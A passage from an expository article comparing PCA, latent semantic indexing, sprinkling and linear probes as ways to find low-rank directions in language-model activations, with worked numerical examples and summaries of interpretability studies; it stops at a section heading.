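# Supervised low-rank projections of model activations, compared with PCA and linear probes

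## Activations, labels and what a projection keeps

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. In a large language model, each list holds several thousand numbers. To study how the model handles a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or where a named city lies, a researcher collects the lists for many inputs into a large matrix. A low-rank projection reduces this matrix to a few directions by replacing each list with k numbers, called scores, where k is much smaller than the list's original length. In a supervised projection, the researcher chooses the directions using labels, which are the known values of the property for each input.

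Given the activations at one layer and a label for each input, the task is to find a few directions that summarise the activations, predict the label, or affect the model's output. One direction may do all three, but in trained networks different aims often require different directions. The methods differ mainly in which aim they are designed for.

### Activations and the residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector per token, which each layer updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any layer, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers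 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and d = 4096, so it produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each token.

Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting layer normalisation aside, rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it together does not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate therefore has no guaranteed meaning, and the natural unit of analysis is a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates.

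Which token to read depends on the label. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) therefore reads the final token. For word-level labels, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reads the word's last token. The choice can matter a good deal in chat models, where the last token of the input is often a formatting character that is identical across prompts. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a linear classifier reached about 93% accuracy at a trailing newline and 99.2% at the last content token. The steering vector (a direction added to change the output) computed from the same activations had length 2.62 at the newline and 30.30 at the content token.

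*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that, in the HuggingFace code for Qwen2 and Llama models, the list of hidden states starts with the embedding, continues with the raw residual stream, and ends with a vector that has already passed through the final normalisation. If variance is plotted against depth from that list, the last point is on a different scale from the others. Choosing a layer also requires data separate from the test set, because reporting the best of many layers on the test set overstates performance. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses validation examples for this choice.

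### The matrices X and Y

The activation matrix X has n rows and d columns, and each row holds the activations for one input. The label matrix Y has q columns, and its n rows correspond to the same inputs. Y contains numerical labels unchanged. For class labels, it has one column per class, with a one for each input in that class and a zero for every other input.

In a typical numerical case, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses 39,585 place names from a data set by Gurnee and Tegmark. The activations come from the residual stream at the last token of each name, and the labels are latitude and longitude. For Llama-2-7B, X has 4,096 columns and Y has two. In a typical classification case, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses prompts that list 20 objects in 20 boxes, and the label is each box's position in the list. A thousand prompts give 20,000 rows, 1,280 activation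 columns and 20 label columns, and chance accuracy is 5%. The test set is a separate thousand prompts. Splitting by prompt is correct here because rows from the same prompt share most of their text.

Centring means subtracting each column's average over the training rows from every row, including held-out rows. X is centred from here on unless stated otherwise, and so is Y wherever a formula needs it. Some studies, including *Shifting Mechanisms*, also divide each column by its standard deviation. This changes which directions have large variance, so variance figures from standardised and raw activations are not comparable.

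### Covariance, singular values and the best rank-k summary

The covariance matrix of the activations is

C = XᵀX / n.

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the activations along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. The total variance is tr(C), the sum of the diagonal entries.

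The singular value decomposition writes X as a product of three matrices:

X = USVᵀ.

U and V have perpendicular columns of unit length, and S is diagonal with the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying out X = USVᵀ gives a sum of terms sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which combines a pattern over the coordinates (vᵢ) with a profile over the inputs (uᵢ). Since C = V(S²/n)Vᵀ, the columns of V are the principal directions of the data, and the variance along vᵢ is λᵢ = sᵢ²/n.

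The rank of X is the number of its non-zero singular values, which equals the number of linearly independent rows. A centred matrix with n rows has rank at most n − 1. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the rank is usually 999. A linear map can then fit any training labels exactly, even random ones, so a perfect fit on the training rows is not evidence that the activations are related to the labels.

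Keeping the k largest singular values and dropping the rest gives Xₖ = UₖSₖVₖᵀ. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no matrix of rank k or less comes closer to X in squared error:

‖X − Xₖ‖² = sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. The theorem guarantees the best summary under one particular measure of loss, which counts an error in any direction equally. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, writes the general case as δᵀMδ for an error vector δ. Setting M to the identity gives ordinary squared error; an M that weights errors by their effect on the model's predictions gives a different best subspace from the same activations. Labels do not enter the theorem at all.

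### Orthogonal and oblique projection

Let V now be any d × k matrix with perpendicular unit columns. The scores are Z = XV, and the orthogonal projection places them back in the original space:

X̂ = XVVᵀ.

Each activation drops straight down onto the subspace, and what it loses is perpendicular to what it keeps.

An oblique projection reads the scores with one set of directions and writes them back with another. With the reading directions as columns of A and the writing directions as columns of B,

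X̂ = XA(BᵀA)⁻¹Bᵀ.

An oblique projection moves an activation onto a line at a slant rather than at a right angle. Take the activation (4, 1) and the line through the origin and (1, 1). Orthogonal projection gives (2.5, 2.5) and leaves a remainder of (1.5, −1.5). An oblique projection that uses only the second coordinate, and multiplies it by (1, 1), gives (1, 1) and leaves a remainder of (3, 0), where the second coordinate is zero. Oblique projections arise because the weights that best extract a label usually differ from the direction in which activations move when the label changes.

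### Whitening

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. One choice is

W = C^(−1/2) = VΛ^(−1/2)Vᵀ,

with V from the singular value decomposition and Λ the diagonal matrix of the variances λᵢ; XW then has the identity as its covariance. A stretched, tilted cloud of points becomes a round one. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, explains why other choices work as well: a round cloud stays round under any further rotation.

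Whitening also connects orthogonal and oblique projections. An orthogonal projection onto a unit vector u in whitened coordinates becomes an oblique projection in the original coordinates. Its reading direction is a = C^(−1/2)u and its writing direction is b = C^(1/2)u, so b = Ca. Each entry of b is therefore the covariance between the corresponding coordinate and the score.

Whitening magnifies noise in directions with almost no variance, because it divides by the square root of a number close to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore add a floor of 10⁻⁴λ₁ to every λᵢ before dividing. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, however, one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. The other 3,583 directions have an average variance a few hundred times below the floor, so most of them stay far from unit variance even after whitening.

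### Variance captured and label fit

For an orthogonal projection, the variance captured is

tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C) = 1 − ‖X − XVVᵀ‖² / ‖X‖²,

the share of total variance that the kept scores rebuild along their own directions. Reconstruction error is the remaining share. A regression from the scores back to X can rebuild somewhat more, since discarded coordinates may correlate with kept ones; for the principal directions the two figures coincide.

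A high share of explained variance can mislead because it is an average that weights each direction by its variance. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned features. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal direction. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B these sit mainly at the first token, and dropping that position cut the first direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. A Llama data set that contains only final tokens should therefore largely avoid the problem, but a Qwen data set may not.

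Label fit measures how well the scores predict Y. For numerical labels, a regression fitted on the training rows produces predictions Ŷ, and

R² = 1 − ‖Y − Ŷ‖² / ‖Y − Ȳ‖²,

where Ȳ repeats the average label. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and on held-out rows it can fall below zero. For classes the usual measure is accuracy, which needs the chance level beside it. Label fit always refers to held-out data here unless stated otherwise.

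The two quantities can take almost any combination of values. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) computed how much variance lies along the direction that a classifier uses to tell true statements from false ones. Across eight tasks at one layer, the share ranged from 0.49% to 29.3%. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the regression, predicting activations from labelled properties to measure the share of variance that the labels account for.

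### Three questions

What varies in the activations is a question about X alone, and the covariance matrix answers it.

Testing what can be read from a model's activations requires labels, a predictor, held-out rows and a baseline. Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places from fixed word vectors, without running a language model on the input, and reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with roughly 0.9 for Llama-2 activations. Much of the geographic information that can be read from the activations was thus already available from word associations.

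Whether the model uses a direction is a causal question. Testing it requires intervening on the activation along that direction and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Evidence on one question is a poor guide to the others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that classifies new inputs by an easy feature and a hard one, both with perfect accuracy. The easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%, although the network computes its output from each in the same way. A researcher who ranked directions by variance could easily discard the hard feature as noise.

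High variance also doesn't show that a direction has a large effect on the model's output. After the third block of GPT-2, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, yet *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions. Quemy pushed GPT-2's final-layer activations by a fixed small amount and measured the shift in the output distribution. The shift was 0.12 nats along the top eight variance directions, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along directions chosen for their effect on the output. High-variance directions can still matter, though. When Delisle and Tan fixed the first principal score at its overall average in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but when they used the average for the same token position, it stayed at 2.60. Later layers evidently need the large value at the right token position,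 but hardly depend on how it differs between texts.

Activations may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later step uses. They may also contain information that the model uses but a linear classifier can't easily read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in an image model that counts objects. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the object tokens, but replacing them changed the answer. The experiment used one small model and synthetic images.

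In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth classifier for Gemma-2-9B into features. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of true/false answers, while removing features that mattered only to the classifier flipped 6%. The difference was smaller on a held-out split, at 12% against 8.5%. Lampinen and colleagues call something a representation only if it can be decoded reliably and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

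### The two-coordinate example

A small artificial data set makes the methods easy to compare. Each activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1. (One ±1 column is enough because two 0/1 columns would be negatives of each other after centring.) The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), respectively. Within each class, the activations follow a Gaussian distribution in which x₁ has variance 9, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

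The overall mean is zero, so the data are already centred. The total covariance is the covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means:

| | within classes | class means | total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| variance of x₁ | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| variance of x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| covariance of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Total variance is 10 + 2 = 12, of which the class means account for 2, or one sixth. The two coordinates correlate only because both shift with the class.

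Most of the variance lies along x₁, where the class means are 2 apart but the within-class standard deviation is 3, so the classes overlap heavily. Along x₂ the means are also 2 apart, but the standard deviation is 1, so the classes separate much better. A network could compute its output from x₁, x₂ or any mixture of them without changing the covariance matrix, so the data don't show which of these a model uses.

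## Fitting without labels: latent semantic indexing and PCA

Researchers used low-rank summaries to search text long before modern language models. Latent semantic indexing applies the singular value decomposition to a table of word counts. Principal component analysis (PCA) applies it to centred data of any kind, including activations. Both methods find the directions in which the data vary most, without using labels, so these directions match a given label only if the label is a large source of variance in the chosen data.

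### Latent semantic indexing

Most search systems of the 1980s matched the words in a query against those in each document. They missed relevant documents that used different words for the same thing, and returned irrelevant ones that used the same word in another sense. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) treated the words in a document as an incomplete sample of the words that could have described its topic. They estimated the missing words from patterns across the whole collection.

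The data form a matrix with one row per document and one column per word, and each entry is the number of times the word occurs in the document. Unlike the activation matrix, it is not centred. In a small example, the rows are nine titles of technical memos and the columns are the 12 words that occur in more than one title. Five titles (c1 to c5) are about human-computer interaction and four (m1 to m4) are about graph theory. Truncating the decomposition at k = 2 gives each title two scores, its row of UₖSₖ.

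The words "human" and "user" never occur in the same title, so their columns have an inner product of zero. But both occur in titles with "interface", "system", "computer" and "EPS" (the name of a system). With only two directions, the decomposition has to give similar descriptions to words that occur alongside the same words. The cosine between the columns for "human" and "user" rises from 0 in the original matrix to about 0.89 in the rank-2 version. The entry for "human" in title c3, which does not contain the word, rises from 0 to 0.38. Deerwester and colleagues designed the method to depart from the original counts in this way, because they assume that some of the zeros should have been ones.

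A new document needs no new decomposition. If x is its row of word counts, its position is

u = xVₖSₖ⁻¹,

and multiplying by Sₖ gives its scores, xVₖ. This step is called folding in, and it treats a query as a very short document. The query "human computer interaction" contains two of the 12 indexed words. Titles c3 and c5 contain neither, so word matching misses both. Using the rounded values in the paper's appendix, the cosine between the query and c3 is 0.998 after folding in, and the cosine with c5 is 0.90. For the four graph theory titles it lies between −0.15 and 0.05.

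Folding in leaves the directions unchanged, so they can't adapt to topics absent from the original collection. In *Information Retrieval*, Dumais describes a collection of about 742,000 documents that was too large to decompose. Her group fitted the directions to a sample of less than 10% and folded in the rest. Retrieval remained good, but she notes that folding in eventually loses accuracy, especially when a collection changes quickly.

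### Term weighting and the choice of rank

Raw counts give common words a large influence on the leading directions, so most applications reweight the matrix first. A typical scheme takes the logarithm of each count and multiplies it by the logarithm of N/N_w, where N is the number of documents and N_w is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document therefore gets a weight of zero. Reweighting changes the lengths of the columns, which changes the directions that the decomposition ranks highest. Deerwester and colleagues left reweighting out of their tests to measure the basic method alone.

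The researchers tried several values of k and kept the one that gave the best retrieval. On MED, a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts with 30 test queries, average precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) rose from 0.25 with 10 directions to 0.52 with 100. Choosing k this way uses labels of which documents are relevant, although the decomposition itself does not. The researchers also chose k on the same queries they used to report performance.

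The singular values are little help in choosing k, the number of directions to keep, because Dumais never found a sharp bend in their curve. As k increased, retrieval improved rapidly to a peak, then declined slowly towards the level of word matching as k approached the number of words. Most of her applications used 100 to 400 directions.

The benefit also depended on the collection. On MED, latent semantic indexing had an average precision of 0.51, compared with 0.45 for word matching. On CISI, a set of 1,460 information science abstracts, both scored 0.11. Deerwester and colleagues suspected that MED had been assembled from keyword searches for the 30 test topics, which would make its topics unusually distinct. They also suspected that the CISI abstracts were too similar to separate. If so, the leading directions helped where the search topics were also the main source of variance.

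Latent semantic indexing loses some information. It gives each word a single position, so a word with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", lands at a weighted average of them that may match none. Sebastiani, in *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, adds that the method is good at combining many words that each carry a little evidence about a category, but can lose a single word that identifies the category well. Such a word may account for very little of the variance in the whole collection.

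### PCA as the same computation

PCA keeps the leading principal directions of the activations, the solutions v of Cv = λv with the largest λ. It requires only centring the activations and truncating the decomposition. Its scores XVₖ equal UₖSₖ, the document scores of latent semantic indexing. Projecting a held-out activation onto fixed components is the same step as folding in a document.

Centring matters because, without it, the decomposition describes

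XᵀX/n = C + x̄x̄ᵀ,

where x̄ is the average activation written as a column. If the average is long compared with the spread around it, the first direction points roughly along the average and describes what all inputs have in common. Word counts have the same problem: in the nine-title example, all 12 words have positive weights on the first direction. Centring a word-count matrix has a practical cost, though. More than 99% of the entries for MED are zeros, which a computer need not store, and subtracting column averages would replace almost all of them with non-zero numbers. Activations are dense to begin with, so centring costs nothing.

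The entries of an activation matrix can be positive or negative, and a zero does not mean that something is absent. The sign of a component is arbitrary because v and −v satisfy the same equation, so two runs may produce mirror images of the same plot.

The largest difference is that activation coordinates have no names. A reader can list the words with the largest weights on a direction from latent semantic indexing and guess what it represents. For activations, the researcher has to look at the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, or compare the scores with known properties of the inputs. Even then, a component need not correspond to a single property. PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular and its scores uncorrelated, but two properties of a text, such as length and topic, can be correlated and shift the activations along directions that are not perpendicular.

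### Fitting PCA to activations

1. Choose the inputs, the layer and the token positions. Set aside the held-out inputs, and stack the remaining activations into X.
2. Rescale the rows or columns if needed.
3. Subtract each column's training average, and save the averages.
4. Compute the k largest singular values and the matching columns of V. If X is too large for memory, accumulate the d × d matrix C in batches and compute its leading eigenvectors.
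5. Divide each λᵢ by tr(C) to get the component's share of the variance. Since tr(C) = ‖X‖²/n, this does not require the remaining components.
6. Apply the same rescaling and the saved averages to the held-out activations, multiply by Vₖ, and compute the variance captured there too. With few inputs and thousands of coordinates, this figure can be well below the training figure, because some components fit chance patterns in the sample.

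Which tokens to include depends on the question. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave six language models prompts with five example word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a query word whose partner the model had to supply. They included every token, scaled each activation to unit length and centred the columns. Thirty components captured 40 to 90% of the variance, depending on the model and task. In plots of three selected components, the query words, separators and answers formed distinct clusters, so a token's role in the prompt was a visible source of variance. Using one token per prompt, always in the same role, removes that source.

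A few very long activations can dominate the first component. If one activation in a thousand has length 100 and the rest have length 1, the sum of squared entries is 10,999, and the long activation contributes 10,000 of it, or about 91%. Scaling every activation to unit length solves this, as does dropping the affected positions, which are often the first token of the text. If one coordinate varies enormously at all positions, neither fix helps much. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation does help, but it also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise. Two useful checks are whether one coordinate supplies most of the first component's weight and whether the component remains when the first token is left out.

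The choice of k depends on what the scores are for. Two or three components are enough for a plot. Researchers who train a linear probe on the scores can choose k by validation accuracy. When PCA is a baseline for intervention methods, researchers normally set k to the number of directions those methods use.

High-variance components can differ greatly in their effect on the model. For each of their 30 components, Lee and Vijayan measured how well a regression predicted the answer's score from the scores of the query and the separator. They then pushed the last separator's activation along the three best-predicted components and, separately, by the same distance along the three worst-predicted ones. In three of the four models tested, pushing along the best-predicted components changed the answer in 96 to 100% of trials, compared with 1 to 25% for the worst-predicted ones. In Gemma 3 27B,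 the rates were about 70% and at most 2% on each of two tasks, but 9% and 6% on the task of matching products to companies.

### PCA on the two-coordinate example

The total covariance matrix of the two-coordinate example has 10 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues solve

λ² − 12λ + 19 = 0,

which gives λ₁ = 6 + √17 ≈ 10.12 and λ₂ = 6 − √17 ≈ 1.88. The first component points along (1, 0.12), or (0.99, 0.12) at unit length, and captures 10.12/12 ≈ 84% of the variance. It is almost the same as the noisy coordinate x₁.

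The class means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have scores of about ±1.11 on this component. The share of label variance it explains is the variance of these two mean scores divided by the total variance of the scores, 1.11²/10.12 ≈ 12%. Within each class the scores have a standard deviation of 2.98, so classifying each point by the sign of its score is correct with probability Φ(1.11/2.98) ≈ 65%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and chance is 50%.

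| | unit direction | variance captured | label variance explained | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first component | (0.99, 0.12) | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| second component | (−0.12, 0.99) | 16% | 40% | 79% |
| first component, columns standardised | (0.71, 0.71) | 61% | 43% | 81% |

The second component predicts the label much better than the first, although it captures less than a fifth as much variance. Keeping only the first component would retain 84% of the variance but discard most of the label information.

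The last row shows the effect of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. The two coordinates then have equal variance, and the small correlation between them, which comes entirely from the classes, determines the first component. Label fit improves greatly, although the calculation used no labels. Standardising helps here because the noisy coordinate has the larger variance. If x₁ separated the classes well and x₂ were noise, standardising would make the first component worse.

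### True and false statements

In the best-known use of PCA on language models, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected short, unambiguous statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." When they plotted the first principal components of the models' activations, true and false statements formed separate groups. They concluded from these plots, and from probes and interventions, that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of such statements linearly.

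In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed one way this structure could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. Such a network can predict later tokens better if it distinguishes between the two kinds of text. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly.

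Truth is not always a large source of variance, however. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a linear probe on each of nine tasks, using the final token at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study measured the variance along the probe's direction and along the strongest direction perpendicular to it:

| task | along the probe direction | along the strongest perpendicular direction |
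|---|---|---|
| city is in country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| city is not in country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| counting among two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| counting among six cities, two countries | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

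The probe direction accounted for 7.5% of the variance on average, and the strongest perpendicular direction accounted for 26.9%. An average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space accounts for 0.024%, so even the smallest share in the table is about 20 times the average. The figures for the probe direction also include variation among statements with the same truth value, so they overstate how much of the variance is due to truth.

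On the negated and the joined statements, the probe direction held more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, so the first principal component must lie within 45 degrees of it and a PCA plot should show at least some separation. The other seven tasks have no such guarantee. On the task of counting among two cities, a probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, although its direction held only 3.3% of the variance. With five cities, the probe scored a true statement above a false one 82% of the time, and its direction held 1.1% of the variance. A plot of the first few components could easily miss both directions.

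### When PCA finds a label

For two equally common classes with means μ and −μ, the total covariance is

C = C_within + μμᵀ,

where C_within is the covariance inside each class. Suppose that the variance inside each class is σ² in every direction except one, which is perpendicular to μ and has variance τ². With enough data, the first component points along μ if σ² + ‖μ‖² is greater than τ², and along the unrelated direction if it is smaller. A modest change in the data set can therefore turn a plot with two mixed classes into one with two clean clusters, without any change in the model.

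Researchers can make use of this by choosing statements that share a template, have similar lengths and are read at the same token position. Such statements differ in fewer ways unrelated to the label. In the two-coordinate example, suppose x₁ varies within each class mainly because the sentences differ in length, and choosing sentences of similar length reduces this variance from 9 to 1. The first component then becomes (0.71, 0.71). It captures 75% of the variance, explains 67% of label variance and classifies 92% of points correctly. PCA still receives no labels, but the researcher has used knowledge of them to build the data set. A plot that separates the classes cleanly is therefore good evidence that the label affects the activations, but not that it is important in ordinary text.

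It may also be unclear which property separates the clusters. In the early layers of the Llama model, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that a probe trained on statements without "not" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses between affirmative and negated statements accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, while one that keeps its meaning accounted for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the stable direction accounted for more. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, so affirmative statements alone can't distinguish them. PCA of the differences between matched true and false statements has the same ambiguity if every pair is affirmative. Including negated statements resolves the ambiguity but adds variance from negation, which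 may dominate the first component.

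## Adding labels to latent semantic indexing

Latent semantic indexing can discard information that helps predict a label if that information accounts for little of the variance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *Improving Text Classification using Local Latent Semantic Indexing*, trained text classifiers on 6,314 news stories covering 25 topics and tested them on 2,451 others. They scored each topic by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When they replaced more than 5,000 words with 250 directions, average F1 fell only from 85.3 to 83.8 on the most common third of the topics, but from 71.1 to 50.7 on the least common third.

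A researcher can use labels in latent semantic indexing to decide which rows of the matrix to decompose, to add columns to the matrix before decomposing it, or to choose among the resulting components.

### Choosing among the components

The simplest way to add labels is to keep the PCA directions but rank them by how well they fit the labels. In the two-coordinate example, this selects the second component, (−0.12, 0.99), and raises accuracy from 65% to 79%. But this method can't rotate the components, so it can't select the coordinate x₂, which lies between them and would classify 84% of points correctly on its own.

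Ranking components by label fit requires held-out data, because some components correlate with the labels by chance. With 1,000 training inputs, 4,096 coordinates and random labels, the 50 components that correlate best with the labels explain about 28% of the label variance on those inputs. Fifty components chosen by variance would explain about 5%.

In *Supervised Latent Semantic Indexing for document categorization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2004) iteratively select the most discriminative basis vectors and project the documents onto them. The candidate vectors come from class-specific decompositions, so they are not limited to the components of the whole collection. They report good classification with far fewer dimensions. In *Class Selection Based Iterative Supervised Latent Semantic Indexing for Text Categorization*, Wang and Liu (2009) show that an earlier iterative algorithm is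 a special case of a scheme that selects classes step by step. Their own version uses a simple classifier to pick one class at each step and computes a direction for that class only. They report higher accuracy with less computation. Choosing directions one at a time does not guarantee the best set of k directions, though, because two directions that predict the label poorly on their own may predict it well together.

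### Sprinkling

Chakraborti, Lothian and colleagues (2006), in *Sprinkling*, added labels to the matrix by appending artificial words to each training document to represent its class. They then decomposed the enlarged matrix. Two ordinary words that never occur together and have no neighbours in common may now both occur with the same artificial word, in which case the decomposition gives them similar descriptions, as it did for "human" and "user" in the nine-title example. New documents have no artificial words, so they removed the artificial words' columns from the low-rank matrix before classifying.

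This first version gave every class the same number of artificial words. In *Supervised Latent Semantic Indexing Using Adaptive Sprinkling*, Chakraborti, Mukras and colleagues (2007) gave more words to classes that are hard to tell apart, using a confusion matrix, which counts how often a classifier mistakes one class for another. With the new scores, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a document by its most similar training documents, became competitive with a support vector machine, one of the strongest text classifiers of the time. The support vector machine also improved.

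In *Sprinkled Latent Semantic Indexing for Text Classification with Background Knowledge*, Yang and King (2008) added unlabelled documents, with zeros in the label columns. They used newsgroup posts, university web pages and company web pages, each reduced to 1,000 words, and gave each class four artificial words. With 1 to 100 labelled documents and a nearest-neighbour classifier, combining the artificial words with unlabelled documents performed best overall on all three collections. The unlabelled documents were the test documents, so the result applies only when a researcher already has the texts to be classified.

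The artificial words can also represent uncertain labels. Hingmire and Chakraborti (2014), in *Sprinkling Topics for Weakly Supervised Text Classification*, asked annotators to label a few automatically discovered topics instead of individual documents. They estimated each document's probability of belonging to each class and added artificial words in proportion to those probabilities, up to ten per class. They used a probabilistic topic model in place of the singular value decomposition. Average F1 was higher with sprinkling than without it on five of nine tasks, lower on three and the same on one. The largest gain was 0.061, for separating politics posts from religion posts.

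### What the label columns do

Sprinkling decomposes the matrix [X, sY], where s sets the weight of the labels. Its left singular vectors, which give the scores of the training inputs up to scale, are the eigenvectors of

[X, sY][X, sY]ᵀ = XXᵀ + s²YYᵀ.

The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs. With uncentred 0/1 labels, the second term, s²YYᵀ, adds s² to the entry for each pair from the same class, so the decomposition treats the two inputs as more similar than they are by content alone. Appending m copies of each label column adds YYᵀ m times, which is the same as setting s = √m. Yang and King's four words per class correspond to s = 2, and adaptive sprinkling gives each class its own s.

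In *Multi-Label Informed Latent Semantic Indexing*, Yu, Yu and Tresp (2005) looked for k uncorrelated scores that reconstruct both the documents X and the labels Y, weighting the squared error by 1 − β for X and β for Y. They proved that the best scores are the leading eigenvectors of (1 − β)XXᵀ + βYYᵀ. Dividing this matrix by 1 − β gives the sprinkling matrix with s² = β/(1 − β), which has the same eigenvectors.

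The effect on the activation directions follows from the right singular vectors. Take a single label with variance 1, and let c = XᵀY/n be its covariance with each coordinate. Split a right singular vector into an activation part a and a label entry b. The eigenvector equations are

Ca + sbc = λa,

s(cᵀa) + s²b = λb.

Solving the second for b and substituting it into the first gives

(C + θccᵀ)a = λa, with θ = s²/(λ − s²).

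The activation part is therefore an eigenvector of the sum of the ordinary covariance matrix C and an extra term along c. In the two-coordinate example, c is the class mean μ = (1, 1). C already contains the term μμᵀ, and sprinkling multiplies that term by 1 + θ. The first direction is the one PCA would find if the class means were √(1 + θ) times as far apart.

| s | activation part | equivalent distance between means | variance captured | accuracy from activations | accuracy with label column kept |
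|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.12) | × 1 | 84% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | (1, 0.35) | × 1.8 | 81% | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | (1, 0.92) | × 7.0 | 61% | 73% | 100% |
| very large | (1, 1) | no limit | 58% | 74% | 100% |

As s grows, the direction approaches the mean difference and its accuracy rises toward 74%. This is better than the first principal component but worse than the second, which reaches 79%. The mean difference gives equal weight to x₁ and x₂, although x₁ has nine times the variance within each class.

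### Sprinkling activations

The following transfer of sprinkling to language-model activations is a construction, not an established method. Its main difficulty appears in the last column of the table. Training inputs have labels and test inputs do not, so a score that includes the label column can separate the training classes almost perfectly without helping on new inputs. In Yang and King's procedure, the training documents keep their scores from the enlarged matrix, while test documents receive scores from their words alone. For activations, it is safer to compute both sets of scores in the same way:

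1. Centre X and Y using the training averages.
2. Choose a starting value of s. Yu and colleagues gave the two parts equal total weight, which here means s²‖Y‖² = ‖X‖².
3. Decompose [X, sY] and keep the first k right singular vectors.
4. Delete the q label entries from each vector. The remaining parts are generally no longer perpendicular or of unit length, so orthonormalise them if the aim is an orthogonal projection.
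5. Compute the scores of training and held-out inputs from activations alone, and train any classifier on these scores.
6. Choose s and k on validation data, then measure label fit on a separate test set.

In the two-coordinate example, equal total weight gives s = √12 ≈ 3.5. The direction is then (1, 0.45) and the accuracy is 68%, so equal weight does not guarantee a large change.

Yu and colleagues dealt with the missing labels differently, by requiring the scores to be a linear function of the words, Xw, during fitting. Principal covariates regression uses the same idea, replacing the labels with their best linear prediction from X. In the two-coordinate example, as β approaches 1, w approaches (1, 9) rather than the mean difference, and accuracy reaches 85%. w can still overfit when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, so Yu and colleagues included an optional penalty on its length.

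They tested the method on 1,600 Reuters stories and 3,588 stories from RCV1, a later Reuters collection, using one fifth of the stories for training. They fitted the projection to 70% of the topics. On these topics, a linear classifier always performed better with the projection's scores than with those from ordinary latent semantic indexing. In most cases it also beat a classifier that used every word, despite having at most one-fiftieth as many inputs.

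Yu and colleagues then reused the projection for the remaining 30% of topics, with new documents. A β of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked well, but with β close to 1 the results were worse than those of ordinary latent semantic indexing. So a projection fitted closely to one set of labels can work less well for another set than an unsupervised projection. The penalty on w was also necessary for the new topics, whereas on the original topics the method worked best with little or no penalty.

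### Decomposing only the inputs near a class
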